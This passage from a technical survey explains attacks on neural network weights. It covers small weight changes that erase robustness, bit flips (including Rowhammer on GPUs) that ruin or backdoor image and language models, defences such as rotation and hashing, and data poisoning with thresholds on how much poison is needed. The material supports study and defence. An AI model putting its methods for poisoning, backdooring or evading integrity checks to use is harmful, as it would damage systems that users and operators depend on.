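| VGG19 | None made | 80 | 45 | 80 | 45 |
| | 2% | 80 | 39 | 78 | 38 |
| | 6% | 79 | 36 | 76 | 22 |
| | 10% | 78 | 34 | 77 | 8 |
| ResNet56 | None made | 83 | 49 | 83 | 49 |
| | 2% | 82.9 | 48.0 | 84 | 39 |
| | 6% | 82.3 | 47.5 | 86 | 14 |
| | 10% | 81.0 | 45.5 | 87 | 1 |

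At 10%, the attack removes almost all the robustness of both networks. VGG19 loses 3 points of ordinary accuracy, and its attack scores 0.79. ResNet56 gains 4 points, and its attack scores 0.98. The gain may occur because the attack largely undoes adversarial training, which usually lowers ordinary accuracy, as it did in the SAM comparison. Using adversarially trained networks also limits what the experiment shows, since a network without that training would have little robustness to lose at this radius.

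Small changes did much less, and at 2% the chosen change hurt VGG19's robustness hardly more than a random one. Extra depth made the attack stronger, in line with the theory for deep networks. A 4% change cut the original VGG19's robust accuracy from 45% to 30%, and cut that of a version with 32 more layers from 44% to 19%, though the deeper network also lost 5 points of ordinary accuracy. Making the network up to 2.5 times wider had no clear effect, even though the one-layer proof depends on width.

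Yu and colleagues also tried an attack that only swaps pairs of weights within a layer, so the distribution of each layer's weights stays exactly the same and inspecting it would not reveal the attack. Swaps in 20 of ResNet56's weight matrices cut robust accuracy to 18% and left ordinary accuracy at 78%. In the 2023 conference version, they report that the attacks also work on networks trained with various other robust training methods.

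Test accuracy is therefore an unreliable check for corruption. An engineer who compared the two versions of ResNet56 on ordinary test images would choose the corrupted one, because it scores 87% and the other scores 83%. Testing both on adversarial examples would expose the damage, but it would not reliably expose every kind of change. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin show in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that direct changes to the weights can also plant a backdoor with a hidden trigger, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would reveal either kind of tampering, but a customer who has paid someone else to train the network may not have one.

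## Flipping stored bits

Computers store each weight as a string of bits, and a memory fault typically flips one of them from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A single flip changes only one weight, but it can multiply that weight by more than 10³⁸. Most of the attacks in earlier sections instead changed millions of weights by a small amount each. Researchers have also flipped bits in weights on real machines without having permission to write to those weights.

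### What one bit is worth

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa, which holds the significant digits. For example, a weight of 0.05 is 1.6 × 2⁻⁵. The format stores the exponent with 127 added, so −5 becomes 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128, which turns 122 into 250 and 2⁻⁵ into 2¹²³, so the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Flipping the next exponent bit, from 1 to 0, shrinks the weight almost to zero.

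To save memory, engineers often quantise a trained network, rounding its weights to a coarser format such as 8-bit integers. Each weight becomes a whole number of steps from −128 to 127, and a group of weights shares one step size. If the largest weight in a group is 0.5, the step is 0.5/127, or about 0.004, and a weight of 0.05 rounds to 13 steps. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it moves the weight by 128 steps, from 13 to −115.

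| Format | Bit flipped | 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | Lowest mantissa bit | 0.049999997 |
| | Sign bit | −0.05 |
| | Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| 16-bit float with 5 exponent bits | Top exponent bit | 3,276 |
| 8-bit integer, step 0.5/127 | Lowest bit | 0.047 |
| | Top bit | −0.45 |

Large language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that shortens the mantissa but keeps all 8 exponent bits of the 32-bit format, so a flipped bit can cause the same enormous jumps in a weight. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, note that 8-bit integers are harder to attack because no flip can take a weight outside the format's fixed range.

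A norm ball is a poor way to limit bit flips, because flipping one exponent bit can change a weight by 10³⁷. A more natural limit is the number of flipped bits, with the number format determining how far each weight moves. The gradient doesn't reliably predict the effect of such large changes, because it describes the loss only near the original weights. Trying every combination is also impractical. ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25.6 million weights, has 820 million bits in 32-bit form, and therefore more than 3 × 10¹⁷ pairs of bits.

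### The first studies

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) measured how flipping a single bit affects the accuracy of 19 image classifiers. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. In eight small networks for MNIST digits, they flipped every bit of every weight in turn. The same test would have taken about 942 days for their largest network, so they took shortcuts for the others. For the five ImageNet networks, they flipped only the top exponent bit of 20,000 sampled weights and measured accuracy on a tenth of the validation images.

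In 18 of the 19 networks, 40% to 51% of the weights were vulnerable. The worst single flip destroyed more than 90% of the accuracy in most networks. Dropout and batch normalisation, two common training techniques, did not prevent the damage.

The share is close to half because of the rectifiers. A positive weight that becomes enormous sends an enormous signal to every later layer. When a negative weight becomes enormous, it usually pushes its unit's input below zero, so the rectifier outputs zero and only that unit is silenced. Hong and colleagues replaced the rectifiers in the remaining network with units that let negative signals through, and 99% of that network's weights were vulnerable.

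By these figures, random flips in 32-bit weights are also dangerous. If half the weights are vulnerable and only one of the 32 bits in each matters, a random flip has a 1 in 64 chance of doing serious damage, and 50 random flips are more likely than not to include at least one that does.

Hong and colleagues also tested two ways to limit the damage. Capping each unit's output at 6 cut the share of vulnerable weights in an AlexNet from 47% to 3%. Storing the weights of an MNIST network in a low-precision format cut the share from 50% to between 1% and 2%. However, such changes often require retraining the network from scratch.

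Quantised networks therefore need a more careful attack. Rakin, He and Fan introduced progressive bit search in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019). The search uses the gradient on a batch of test data to find the bit whose flip would raise the loss most, flips it, and repeats on the altered network. It tends to pick the most significant bits of weights with large gradients, because flipping those bits has the largest first-order effect on the loss.

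Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, ran this search on six networks with 8-bit weights and reduced four of them to chance accuracy with 6 to 19 flips. They also cite an earlier study in which the search needed an average of 28 flips to break a ResNet-20, and 541 when each weight had only one bit.

### Two sign bits

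Progressive bit search needs the weights, test data and many runs of the network. Deep Neural Lesion, the method introduced in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026), needs only the weights. It reads them once and picks sign bits to flip. Flipping the sign of a weight w changes it by 2|w|, so the method ranks weights by absolute value. It concentrates on early layers, where an error can spread through all the later ones.

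In convolutional networks, the method flips at most one sign in each filter, because two flips in the same filter can cancel. For example, a filter with weights 1 and −1 on neighbouring pixels detects edges. On a plain area where both pixels equal 1, it outputs 1 − 1 = 0. With the first sign flipped, it outputs −1 − 1 = −2, as if there were a strong edge. With both signs flipped, it outputs −1 + 1 = 0 and still detects edges, but its response to each edge has the opposite sign.

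Flipping two sign bits cut ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 99.8% relative to its original accuracy, leaving it close to the 0.1% that guessing would give. One or two flips also made performance collapse in Mask R-CNN and YOLOv8-seg, which find and outline objects in photographs. The choice of weights matters a great deal. Across 48 ImageNet classifiers, flipping up to 100,000 random sign bits did not consistently lower accuracy.

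Galil and colleagues also attacked Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small layer called the router sends each piece of text to a few of the model's many subnetworks, called experts. Two sign flips, in two different experts, reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 0%, even though most of the text bypasses any given expert. In language models, exponent flips could be even more destructive than sign flips.

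The same ranking can guide a defence. Galil and colleagues report that protecting the most vulnerable sign bits, a small fraction of the total, makes networks substantially harder to damage. This protects against attacks that choose bits in a similar way, but an attacker can also flip exponent bits or find other critical weights.

### Single flips in language models

*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one flip is enough to damage a model, and whether the same flip also damages a related model. Developers often build vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by adding an image component to a public language model and training it further. An attacker could study the public model and then flip the same bit in the vision-language model without seeing its weights.

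Wang and colleagues used three language models and three vision-language models built on each. For each language model, they used several search methods to select 64 bits per method. To test a bit, they converted the block of weights containing it to 8-bit integers, flipped the bit, measured the effect, and restored the weights before testing the next. The table shows how many of the 64 bits cut accuracy by at least half. In each cell, the first figure is for the language model and the second for the vision-language models built on it.

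| Language model | Deep Neural Lesion | Progressive bit search | AttentionBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0, 0 | 3, 5–6 | 0, 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1, 1 | 44, 33–46 | 62, 62–63 |

AttentionBreaker, an evolutionary search, found the largest number of damaging bits in two of the three models but none in Gemma-2. Deep Neural Lesion found almost none, even though two flips had ruined Qwen3 in another test. The tests differed in model, number format and number of flips, so their results do not contradict each other. They do show that one search method cannot establish that a model is safe.

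The jump from 1 to 64 for Llama-2 is probably due to how the test was scored. Guessing scores about 25% on Llama-2's four-option multiple-choice test, but close to zero on the vision-language models' tests, which required written answers. Llama-2 started at 47.1%, so a fall to 25% is a relative drop of only 47%, just short of the threshold. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 8.4 to more than 1,000 for 61 of the 64 bits, so the model was clearly broken.

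The damage transferred even though further training had changed the weights. Gemma-2 was the least affected. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because it has fewer extreme internal signals, but they did not test this.

A fault can also go unnoticed if only accuracy is measured. At least 14 of the bits found by progressive search made Llama-2 give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half the questions while lowering its accuracy by less than 10%.

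Other attackers might want the model to keep working. Guo and colleagues searched for flips that make a language model give a chosen false answer to chosen questions, such as the wrong name for the first US president. They needed fewer than 50 flips, and the models lost little performance on unrelated questions.

*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that raises customers' bills by lengthening a model's answers. The researchers found that a few experts in mixture-of-experts models largely control when an answer ends. Switching off fewer than four experts on average made answers about 60 times longer, often up to the length limit, while leaving the content largely intact. They then produced this effect in four models by flipping bits in the router. If a service charged by the word, its customers would pay far more even though the model still passed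 accuracy tests.

### A few fatal bits among billions

Accidental faults affect bits at random, so their danger depends on how common the critical bits are. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, flipping each bit in its main weight matrices with probability 0.0003. In most trials the model's perplexity stayed close to its normal value of about 25, but in 26 trials it rose above 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442.

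Each trial flipped many bits, so Liu and Chen replayed the flips from some of the catastrophic trials separately. A single flip could reproduce the collapse. Flipping one particular top bit raised OPT-125M's perplexity from 25 to about 2,500, and one flip in Qwen2.5-7B raised perplexity from 6 to 428,000.

In a larger test of 1,000 trials on Qwen2.5-7B, each trial flipped an average of 15.7 million bits, but only 3.4% of the trials pushed the perplexity above 100. If each of these failures came from a single fatal bit, the model has roughly 115 such bits among 52 billion. Random faults rarely hit one, but an attacker who knows the weights can target one directly.

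The damage from a flip depends on the signal that the weight multiplies, because an error of size e in one weight changes a linear layer's output by e times that signal. In OPT-125M, the fatal flips that Liu and Chen traced all affected weights attached to the same signal, which reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A flip in one of those weights therefore changed the layer's output about 30 times as much as the same flip in a weight attached to an ordinary signal.

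Their defence spreads large signals over many weights. For any rotation matrix Q, with QQᵀ equal to the identity,

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW),

so the network can store QᵀW in place of W and rotate its signals before multiplying. Apart from rounding, its answers stay the same. Mixing two signals in this way turns (6, 0) into about (4.2, 4.2). Mixing one signal of 6 evenly across 1,024 positions leaves only 6/32, or about 0.19, at each. An error of 0.5 in one stored weight then changes the output by about 0.09 on account of that signal, where it would have changed it by 3. To save computing time, the method mixes the largest signals most widely and the others less.

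With this defence, none of 1,000 random trials on each of four models pushed the perplexity above 100. Liu and Chen also ran progressive bit search on eight models, letting the attacker see the rotated weights. The search needed between 2 and 18 flips to pass the threshold when the models were undefended. With the defence, it needed 79 flips for OPT-125M and 99 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the other six models were still below the threshold after 100 flips.

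An attacker who knows the rotation can reproduce the original fault exactly, but this took between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes in the three models tested. Another set of flips might do similar damage with fewer changes.

Engineers already rotate weights with an earlier method, QuaRot, to reduce rounding errors. QuaRot also had no failures in the random trials, and against progressive search it matched the new defence on five of the eight models. The new defence's advantage was clearest on small models and in speed. On an NVIDIA H200 processor, the new defence added between 5.2% and 14.1% to the time for reading a prompt and between 0.5% and 9.8% to the time for producing each piece of text.

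### Small parts that stay in high precision

Liu and Chen protect only the large weight matrices. They leave out normalisation layers because their learned scales do not work with the rotation. Abumandour and colleagues attack such layers.

When engineers quantise a network, they usually keep some small sets of numbers in 32-bit form, because rounding errors in them would disturb every calculation that uses them. In image networks these are mainly the biases, constants that each unit adds to its input. In language models they include the scales in the normalisation layers. These numbers take up little space. In the four language models that Abumandour and colleagues tested, the 8-bit weights held more than 99.96% of the bits.

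In a ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights, flipping a random bit in the high-precision numbers typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while flipping one in the 8-bit weights typically had no effect. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that normalisation layers are the most fragile per weight.

The attack uses this difference by flipping random bits within the high-precision parts. The attacker must know the network's structure but doesn't need its weights, any data or gradients. In simulations where every chosen bit flipped, the attack reduced the accuracy of six image and speech networks to chance level in at least 89.8% of runs, using no more than 32 flips. It did the same to the four language models in at least 81.5% of runs, using up to 64 flips. Spreading 64 flips over all the bits left the accuracy of most models almost unchanged.

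Accepting any flip in these parts also makes the attack much easier to carry out, because only some memory cells can be flipped. Suppose one cell in 100 million can be flipped and the attacker can search one gibibyte of memory. The chance of finding a place that flips one particular bit of the network is about 0.26%. For 28 particular bits, the number that progressive search needed on ResNet-20, the chance is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³. If any bit in the high-precision parts will do, the chance of flipping at least one is at least 95%. In simulations of such memory, the attack succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks never succeeded.

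Several defences designed for other bit flips fail against this attack. One limits each layer's outputs to the range seen in normal use, but 8-bit networks already clip their outputs to nearly the same range, so it made no difference. Another adds extra classifiers along the network and picks one at random for each input. The corrupted biases lie so early in the network that they affect nearly all the classifiers, so the median number of flips needed rose only from 4 to 6. Further training during use repaired some of the damage in two of the six networks, but even in those two, average accuracy fell from about 95% to 25% or lower.

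### What attackers have done on real hardware

All of these attacks require a way to change the memory or storage that holds the weights. Galil and colleagues list several, including malicious software that controls the operating system, compromised firmware, and plug-in devices that can write directly to memory. An attacker with that much control could overwrite the whole model, so flipping only two bits mainly helps them avoid notice. Needing only a few flips matters more when the attacker has no permission to write to the memory and must rely on a hardware fault.

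Rowhammer is the best-studied fault of this kind. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. Reading one row repeatedly makes charge leak from nearby rows, which flips some of their bits. A program can therefore alter another program's data on the same machine. It can flip only the bits in vulnerable cells, whose locations differ from chip to chip.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most neural networks. They flipped eight bits across four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000. They then attacked five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights, trying each flip on up to 50 weights per network and recording the largest drop in accuracy.

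Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit, and each cut the accuracy of all five networks from between 57% and 80% to 0.12% or less. Two others hit the mantissa and lowered accuracy by no more than 0.08 percentage points, as expected from the number format. The experiment also depended on favourable conditions, since the attacker and the victim shared a GPU and its memory, and error correction was off. Two other GPUs, an A100 and an RTX 3080, showed no flips.

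Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits that let it repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. On the A6000, turning it on used about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. SecurityWeek reported that NVIDIA confirmed the findings in 2025 and told customers that error correction can prevent the attack.

That advice no longer suffices for some GPUs. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to read the rows more intensively, which produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, where the earlier study had found 16. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. With error correction on, double flips crashed the GPU about once an hour. One triple flip got past the error correction, which treated it as a single error and flipped a fourth bit.

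The researchers used such errors to take full control of the host computer. An attacker with that control can change any weights the computer holds, though the researchers did not attack a neural network in that experiment. They found no flips on the newer GPUs they tested or on those with HBM, the stacked memory in server processors such as the A100. So far, the evidence of flips in GPU memory comes from workstation models that share one older design.

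Networks that run on ordinary processors can be attacked too. Abumandour and colleagues tested their attack on an Intel server whose memory had a standard protection against Rowhammer. The attacking program had no special privileges and no copy of the model file. For nine of the ten networks, median accuracy fell to at most 0.3 percentage points above guessing. For the tenth, a ResNet-50, it fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, compared with 11.2% for guessing. About 37 bits per million in this memory could be flipped, far more than in the hardest simulations. Newer DDR5 memory is harder to attack. Guo and colleagues describe a first study that succeeded on only one of ten modules, and a later one that produced flips reliably.

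### Checking the weights in memory

An attack may need only one or two flips, but an engineer can detect them without predicting which bits will change. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file or a block of memory, and changing any single bit changes the code. The engineer can compute the hash of the original weights, store it somewhere safe, and periodically compare it with the hash of the weights in memory. Checking the file on disk would not reveal the attack, because Rowhammer changes only the copy in memory. Reloading the file therefore repairs the damage.

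Abumandour and colleagues note that most defences for neural networks protect only the main weights. One defence hashes only the layers that a gradient-based search would target, and another protects the top bits of 8-bit weights. Neither catches flips in the biases or normalisation layers.

Speed is the other difficulty. RADAR, one of the defences that Liu and Chen tested, computes a very short code for each group of 512 weights every time the network uses them. This check added less than 5% to the time to read a prompt, but on the two largest models it more than doubled the time to produce each token. Short codes are also easier to evade. An attacker who knew the system could flip a second bit in the same group to keep the code unchanged.

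Detecting an error is also easier than repairing it. When RADAR detects a fault in a group of weights, it suppresses the group, which works when faults are rare. In Liu and Chen's random trials, flips hit so many groups that this suppression made all four models fail in every trial, although they almost never failed without RADAR.

A slower, complete check every few minutes would avoid most of these problems, but the network could give wrong answers between checks. Administrators can also watch the memory's error counts, since a sudden rise suggests an attack, though triple flips may not raise an alarm. Networks that keep learning during use need a new hash after each approved update. A hash doesn't help against someone who corrupts only the training data, because the trusted copy then contains the damaged weights.

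## Which corrupted models poisoned data can produce

Poisoning data is more practical than flipping bits because the attacker only needs to place examples where a developer will collect them. But training on the poisoned data has to produce the corrupted weights, and for many corrupted models this is impossible unless the attacker supplies a large amount of poison. Lu and colleagues derived a threshold for that amount, which is exact for simple classifiers and a lower limit for deep networks.

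### Getting poison into training data

Developers of language models take most of their training text from the public web, and attackers can change parts of it. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated that attackers can do this by buying expired web addresses that published datasets still link to, or by editing Wikipedia. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls poisoning of web-scale datasets "increasingly practical".

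Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, so Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning through ordinary websites in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They found public comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent web crawl. They then replaced the real comments with test comments in stored copies of such pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the test comments, and 5.5% of the pages where a comment survived passed Dolma 3's filters for repetition, language and quality. Multiplied together, these three figures give an attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of success. An attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which would be feasible with automated commenting. The researchers did not post on live sites, where protections against bots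 could lower the success rate, and other developers' filters may differ.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Including 250 poisoned documents in the training text made every model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

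This attack plants a backdoor, so the models still write normally when the trigger is absent. For an attack meant to lower a model's quality on all inputs, the share of poison matters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the relative rise in a language model's perplexity on clean text is roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share of the training tokens. The exponent depends on the model's size and on how long it has trained.

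Some campaigners already want to cause general damage of this kind. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that asks website owners to hide links that lead crawlers to a nearly endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. It is unclear how much of this code gets past developers' filters, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that nobody had previously measured the output of such tools.

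Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages, so an attacker who used only comments would probably poison no more than a few percent of a corpus's documents, even if they reached every page that had them. The poisoned share of the text would be smaller still, because the test comments averaged fewer than 40 words.

### When a target is reachable

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, split poisoning into two steps. The attacker first chooses bad weights as a target, then looks for data that will make training produce them. Their method repeatedly retrains the model and adds the example whose loss under the current model most exceeds its loss under the target. For models with a convex loss and suitable regularisation, they proved that the trained model gets as close as the attacker likes to any target that some training data could produce.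 They also proved a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples needed to reach a target. With fewer examples, some other model has a lower total loss, so training produces that model instead.

Lu and colleagues ask how much poison a given target requires. Suppose g is the average gradient of the loss over the clean data at the target w, and gₚ is the average gradient over the poisoned data at the same weights. The poisoning ratio ε_d is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The target is poisoning reachable at that ratio if the attacker can choose permitted examples so that

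g + ε_d gₚ = 0.

Training on the mixed data then has no gradient to move it away from w. This requires the poisoned examples to have an average gradient of −g/ε_d. With one poisoned example for every hundred clean ones, that is a hundred times as large as the average gradient of the clean data. Whether this is possible depends on how large a gradient a single example can have at w.

An attacker who can reach the target parameters w with some amount of poisoned data can also reach them with more. Once the poison cancels the clean data's gradient at w, the mixed dataset has an average gradient of zero there, so the attacker can add copies of it as extra poison without changing that average.

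### Regression has no minimum

In least-squares regression, the model predicts a number w·x, and its loss is half the squared error, (w·x − y)²/2. One example has gradient (w·x − y)x, which can be as long as the attacker likes if labels have no limits. To reach any target w, the attacker can make every poisoned example a copy of

x = g, y = w·g + 1/ε_d.

Its gradient is (w·g − y)g = −g/ε_d, as required, so every target is reachable at every positive ratio. A penalty on large weights doesn't change this, because at a fixed target the penalty only adds a fixed term to g.

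For example, suppose 100 clean examples all have x = 1 and y = 1, so the best single weight is 1. The attacker wants it to be −1 and can add one example. If that example also has x = 1, the least-squares weight is the average label, so a label of −201 gives (100 − 201)/101 = −1.

Statisticians have long known that one extreme point can move a least-squares fit arbitrarily far. Lu and colleagues show that the attacker can also choose where the fit ends up. But an absurd label is easy to spot, and a developer who rejects such examples restores a minimum ratio. If every permitted input has length at most R and every permitted label is within S of the target's prediction, each gradient has length at most RS, so the ratio must be at least ‖g‖/(RS).

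### Classification has a threshold

Two-class logistic regression behaves differently. Let t = y(w·x), where y is the label, +1 or −1, and w·x is the score. This number is positive when the target classifies the example correctly, and it grows with the target's confidence in the correct label. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and its gradient is −yx/(1 + eᵗ).

The threshold comes from looking at these gradients only along the direction of w. The inner product ⟨w, g⟩, which adds up the products of matching entries, is the slope of the clean loss as one scales w up. If it is positive, the clean data pull the weights towards zero, and the poison has to pull them outward by the same amount. A single poisoned example pulls outward by

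t/(1 + eᵗ).

If the target misclassifies the example, t is negative and the example pulls inward. If the example is close to the boundary, t and the pull are both small. If the target is correct and very confident, almost no loss remains to reduce, so the pull nearly vanishes. The pull is strongest between these last two cases.

The pull t/(1 + eᵗ) is largest where its derivative is zero, which gives (t − 1)eᵗ = 1. Dividing both sides by e gives (t − 1)eᵗ⁻¹ = 1/e. Lambert's function W(a) is the number v for which veᵛ = a, so t − 1 = W(1/e), or about 0.2785. At this t, about 1.28, the pull equals t − 1, so no example can pull outward by more than about 0.28.

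The poison's total pull is therefore at most 0.2785ε_d per clean example, and it must match ⟨w, g⟩. This gives the threshold

τ = max(⟨w, g⟩/0.2785, 0).

Below τ, no poison can produce the target. To show that τ is also enough, Lu and colleagues place all the poison at one point, x = αg with label +1. The gradients cancel if

ε_d α/(1 + e^(α⟨w, g⟩)) = 1.

If ⟨w, g⟩ is positive, this equation has a solution for α exactly when ε_d is at least τ. If ⟨w, g⟩ is zero or negative, it has a solution at every positive ratio, but the point moves further out as the ratio shrinks. The logistic loss is convex, so weights with zero gradient minimise it, and they are the only minimum if the data vary in every direction.

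A target that gets every clean example wrong with a score of size 1 has ⟨w, g⟩ = 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Its threshold is 2.6 poisoned examples for every clean one.

The constant 0.2785 had already appeared in work on teaching. In *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, Liu and Zhu (2015) studied the minimum number of examples a teacher needs to make a learner arrive at chosen weights w. For logistic regression without an intercept, this number is λ‖w‖²/0.2785, rounded up, where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The penalty pulls the weights inward, as clean data do in poisoning. Least squares with the same penalty needs only one example, which is consistent with the absence of a threshold for regression.

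The threshold also follows from Suya and colleagues' lower bound. Without a penalty, their bound says that for any rival weights v, the number of poisoned examples must be at least

(L(w) − L(v)) / (largest possible value of ℓ(v) − ℓ(w)),

where L is the total loss on the clean data and ℓ is the loss on one example. Suya and colleagues did not report this bound for logistic regression because they could not compute the largest difference exactly. But if v is a slightly shorter copy of w, the numerator is a small fraction of n⟨w, g⟩ for n clean examples, and the denominator is the same fraction of 0.2785. Their ratio is nτ.

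The constant depends on the loss. The hinge loss of support vector machines, max(1 − t, 0), allows an outward pull of up to 1. Lu and colleagues construct a smooth loss that is zero for every correctly classified example, so those examples have no pull. Under that loss, no amount of poison can produce a target that misclassifies any clean data. Developers would have little reason to use it, because its slope is zero at the boundary between the classes.

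### Three points on a line

Lu and colleagues illustrate the threshold with three clean points, the fewest for which logistic regression has a minimum. The points at 1 and −1 have label +, and the point at 0 has label −. The score is w₁x + w₂. They add a second entry, always equal to 1, to each input so that they can treat the intercept w₂ like any other weight.

The best fit to the clean data is (0, ln 2). With these weights, the model gives label + a probability of 2/3 at every position x, which is that label's share of the data. The clean gradient is zero at these weights, so an attacker needs no poisoned data to produce them.

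Suppose the target is twice as long, (0, 2 ln 2). It still labels every point +, but with a probability of 4/5. Every score is now 2 ln 2, or 1.386. Each of the two + points pulls outward by 1.386/5 = 0.277, and the − point pulls inward by 1.386 × 4/5 = 1.109. The average inward pull is

⟨w, g⟩ = (1.109 − 2 × 0.277)/3 = 0.185.

Dividing by 0.2785 gives a threshold of 0.664, which Lu and colleagues round to 0.67. The attacker therefore has to add poison equal to about two-thirds of the clean data just to make the classifier more confident in the answers it already gives.

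Counting points confirms the result. If the attacker adds two points at 0 with label + to the three original points, four of the five points have label +, so the best fit gives that label a probability of 4/5. The ratio of added to original points is 2/3, or 0.667, which is slightly more than 0.664 because the added points have a score of 1.386 instead of the ideal 1.28. Under this target, all ordinary points with label + have the same score wherever they lie, so no smaller ratio would work.

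Halving the clean optimum gives (0, ½ ln 2). Scaling these weights up would lower the clean loss, so ⟨w, g⟩ is negative and τ is zero. Lu and colleagues conclude that any positive amount of poison is enough. But the second entry of the poison point they use isn't 1, as it must be for an ordinary input. An attacker limited to ordinary points has to add enough − points to lower the odds of label + from 2 to √2. This takes about 0.41 poison points for every three clean points, a ratio of 14%.

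### Short targets and distant inputs

The example shows that two classifiers with the same accuracy can have very different thresholds. Shrinking a linear classifier's weights without changing their direction leaves every predicted label the same but brings the scores closer to zero and lowers τ. An attacker who cares only about accuracy should therefore choose a less confident target. Liu and Zhu similarly found that a single example is enough to teach a learner that has no intercept and only has to get the decision boundary right.

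This advantage depends on using inputs far from the clean data. Suppose the target gets every clean example wrong with a score of size 0.1. Then τ is 0.19, but the poison must have scores of about 1.28, nearly 13 times as large. If the developer rejects any input whose score would exceed 0.1, the strongest outward pull falls from 0.28 to 0.1/(1 + e^0.1), or 0.0475, and the required ratio rises to e^0.1, about 1.1.

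The attacker can achieve this ratio by copying the clean data with the labels reversed. One copy of each example would give both labels equal scores, and slightly more than one would give the wrong label the higher score. Shrinking the target further brings the ratio closer to 1 but never below it, provided the limit on scores shrinks in proportion. Restricting the poison can only raise the required ratio, so τ remains a valid lower limit but may be far below the ratio the attacker needs.

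### More classes and deeper networks

With c classes, a linear model has a list of weights for each class, which together form a matrix M. One example now pulls outward by the score of its right label minus the average score, weighting each score by the probability the model gives that label. The pull is strongest when every wrong label scores the same amount u below the right one. It is then

(c − 1)u/(eᵘ + c − 1),

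and its largest possible value is W((c − 1)/e). If G is the clean gradient with respect to M, the threshold becomes

τ(c) = max(⟨M, G⟩/W((c − 1)/e), 0).

The constant is 0.28 for two classes, 1.10 for ten and 3.15 for two hundred. When more wrong labels share the remaining probability, a correctly classified example still has loss to reduce at higher scores, so it can pull harder. For the same ⟨M, G⟩, ten classes need about a quarter as much poison as two. Lu and colleagues nevertheless use the two-class constant in their experiments with 10 and 200 classes because they found it more indicative. Thresholds computed that way are useful estimates, but the theorem doesn't rule out successful attacks below them.

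For more than two classes, passing τ(c) is no longer enough, because the threshold concerns only the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix MᵀG. The poison has to cancel every entry, and each entry pairs one class's weights with the gradient for the same class or another. If the attacker can use any examples, cancelling the whole matrix is necessary and sufficient, provided the matrix is invertible. With cross-entropy, the gradients for the c scores sum to zero, so the matrix is never invertible unless the scores of one class are fixed at zero.

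A neural network's last layer is also a linear model, whose inputs are the signals from the layers before it. The outward pull of an example depends only on its scores and correct label, so the same limit holds whatever the earlier layers do. If the ratio is below τ(c), the poison therefore cannot make the gradient vanish at the target. Above τ(c), the poison still has to cancel the gradients of the earlier layers, and some combinations of signals to the last layer may not correspond to any possible input to the network.

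| Model, with cross-entropy loss | Poison allowed | Ratio below the threshold | Positive ratio at or above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two classes | Any | Unreachable | Reachable |
| Linear, two classes | Restricted | Unreachable | Depends on the restriction |
| Linear, more than two classes | Any | Unreachable | Depends on the whole matrix |
| Neural network | Any | Unreachable | Depends on the earlier layers too |

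An ordinary two-class model with an intercept belongs in the second row, since the constant entry of 1 is itself a restriction.

Poisoning a deep network can also require several different examples. In the two-class linear case, every poisoned example can be a copy of the same point. With more classes, one example's last-layer gradient is a rank-one matrix, so the number of different poisoned examples must be at least the rank of the clean gradient. That rank is at most c − 1, so with ten classes this condition never requires more than nine different examples. The theorem also does not rule out stricter thresholds, because Lu and colleagues show that τ(c) is only one of many conditions they could derive by projecting the gradients in different directions.

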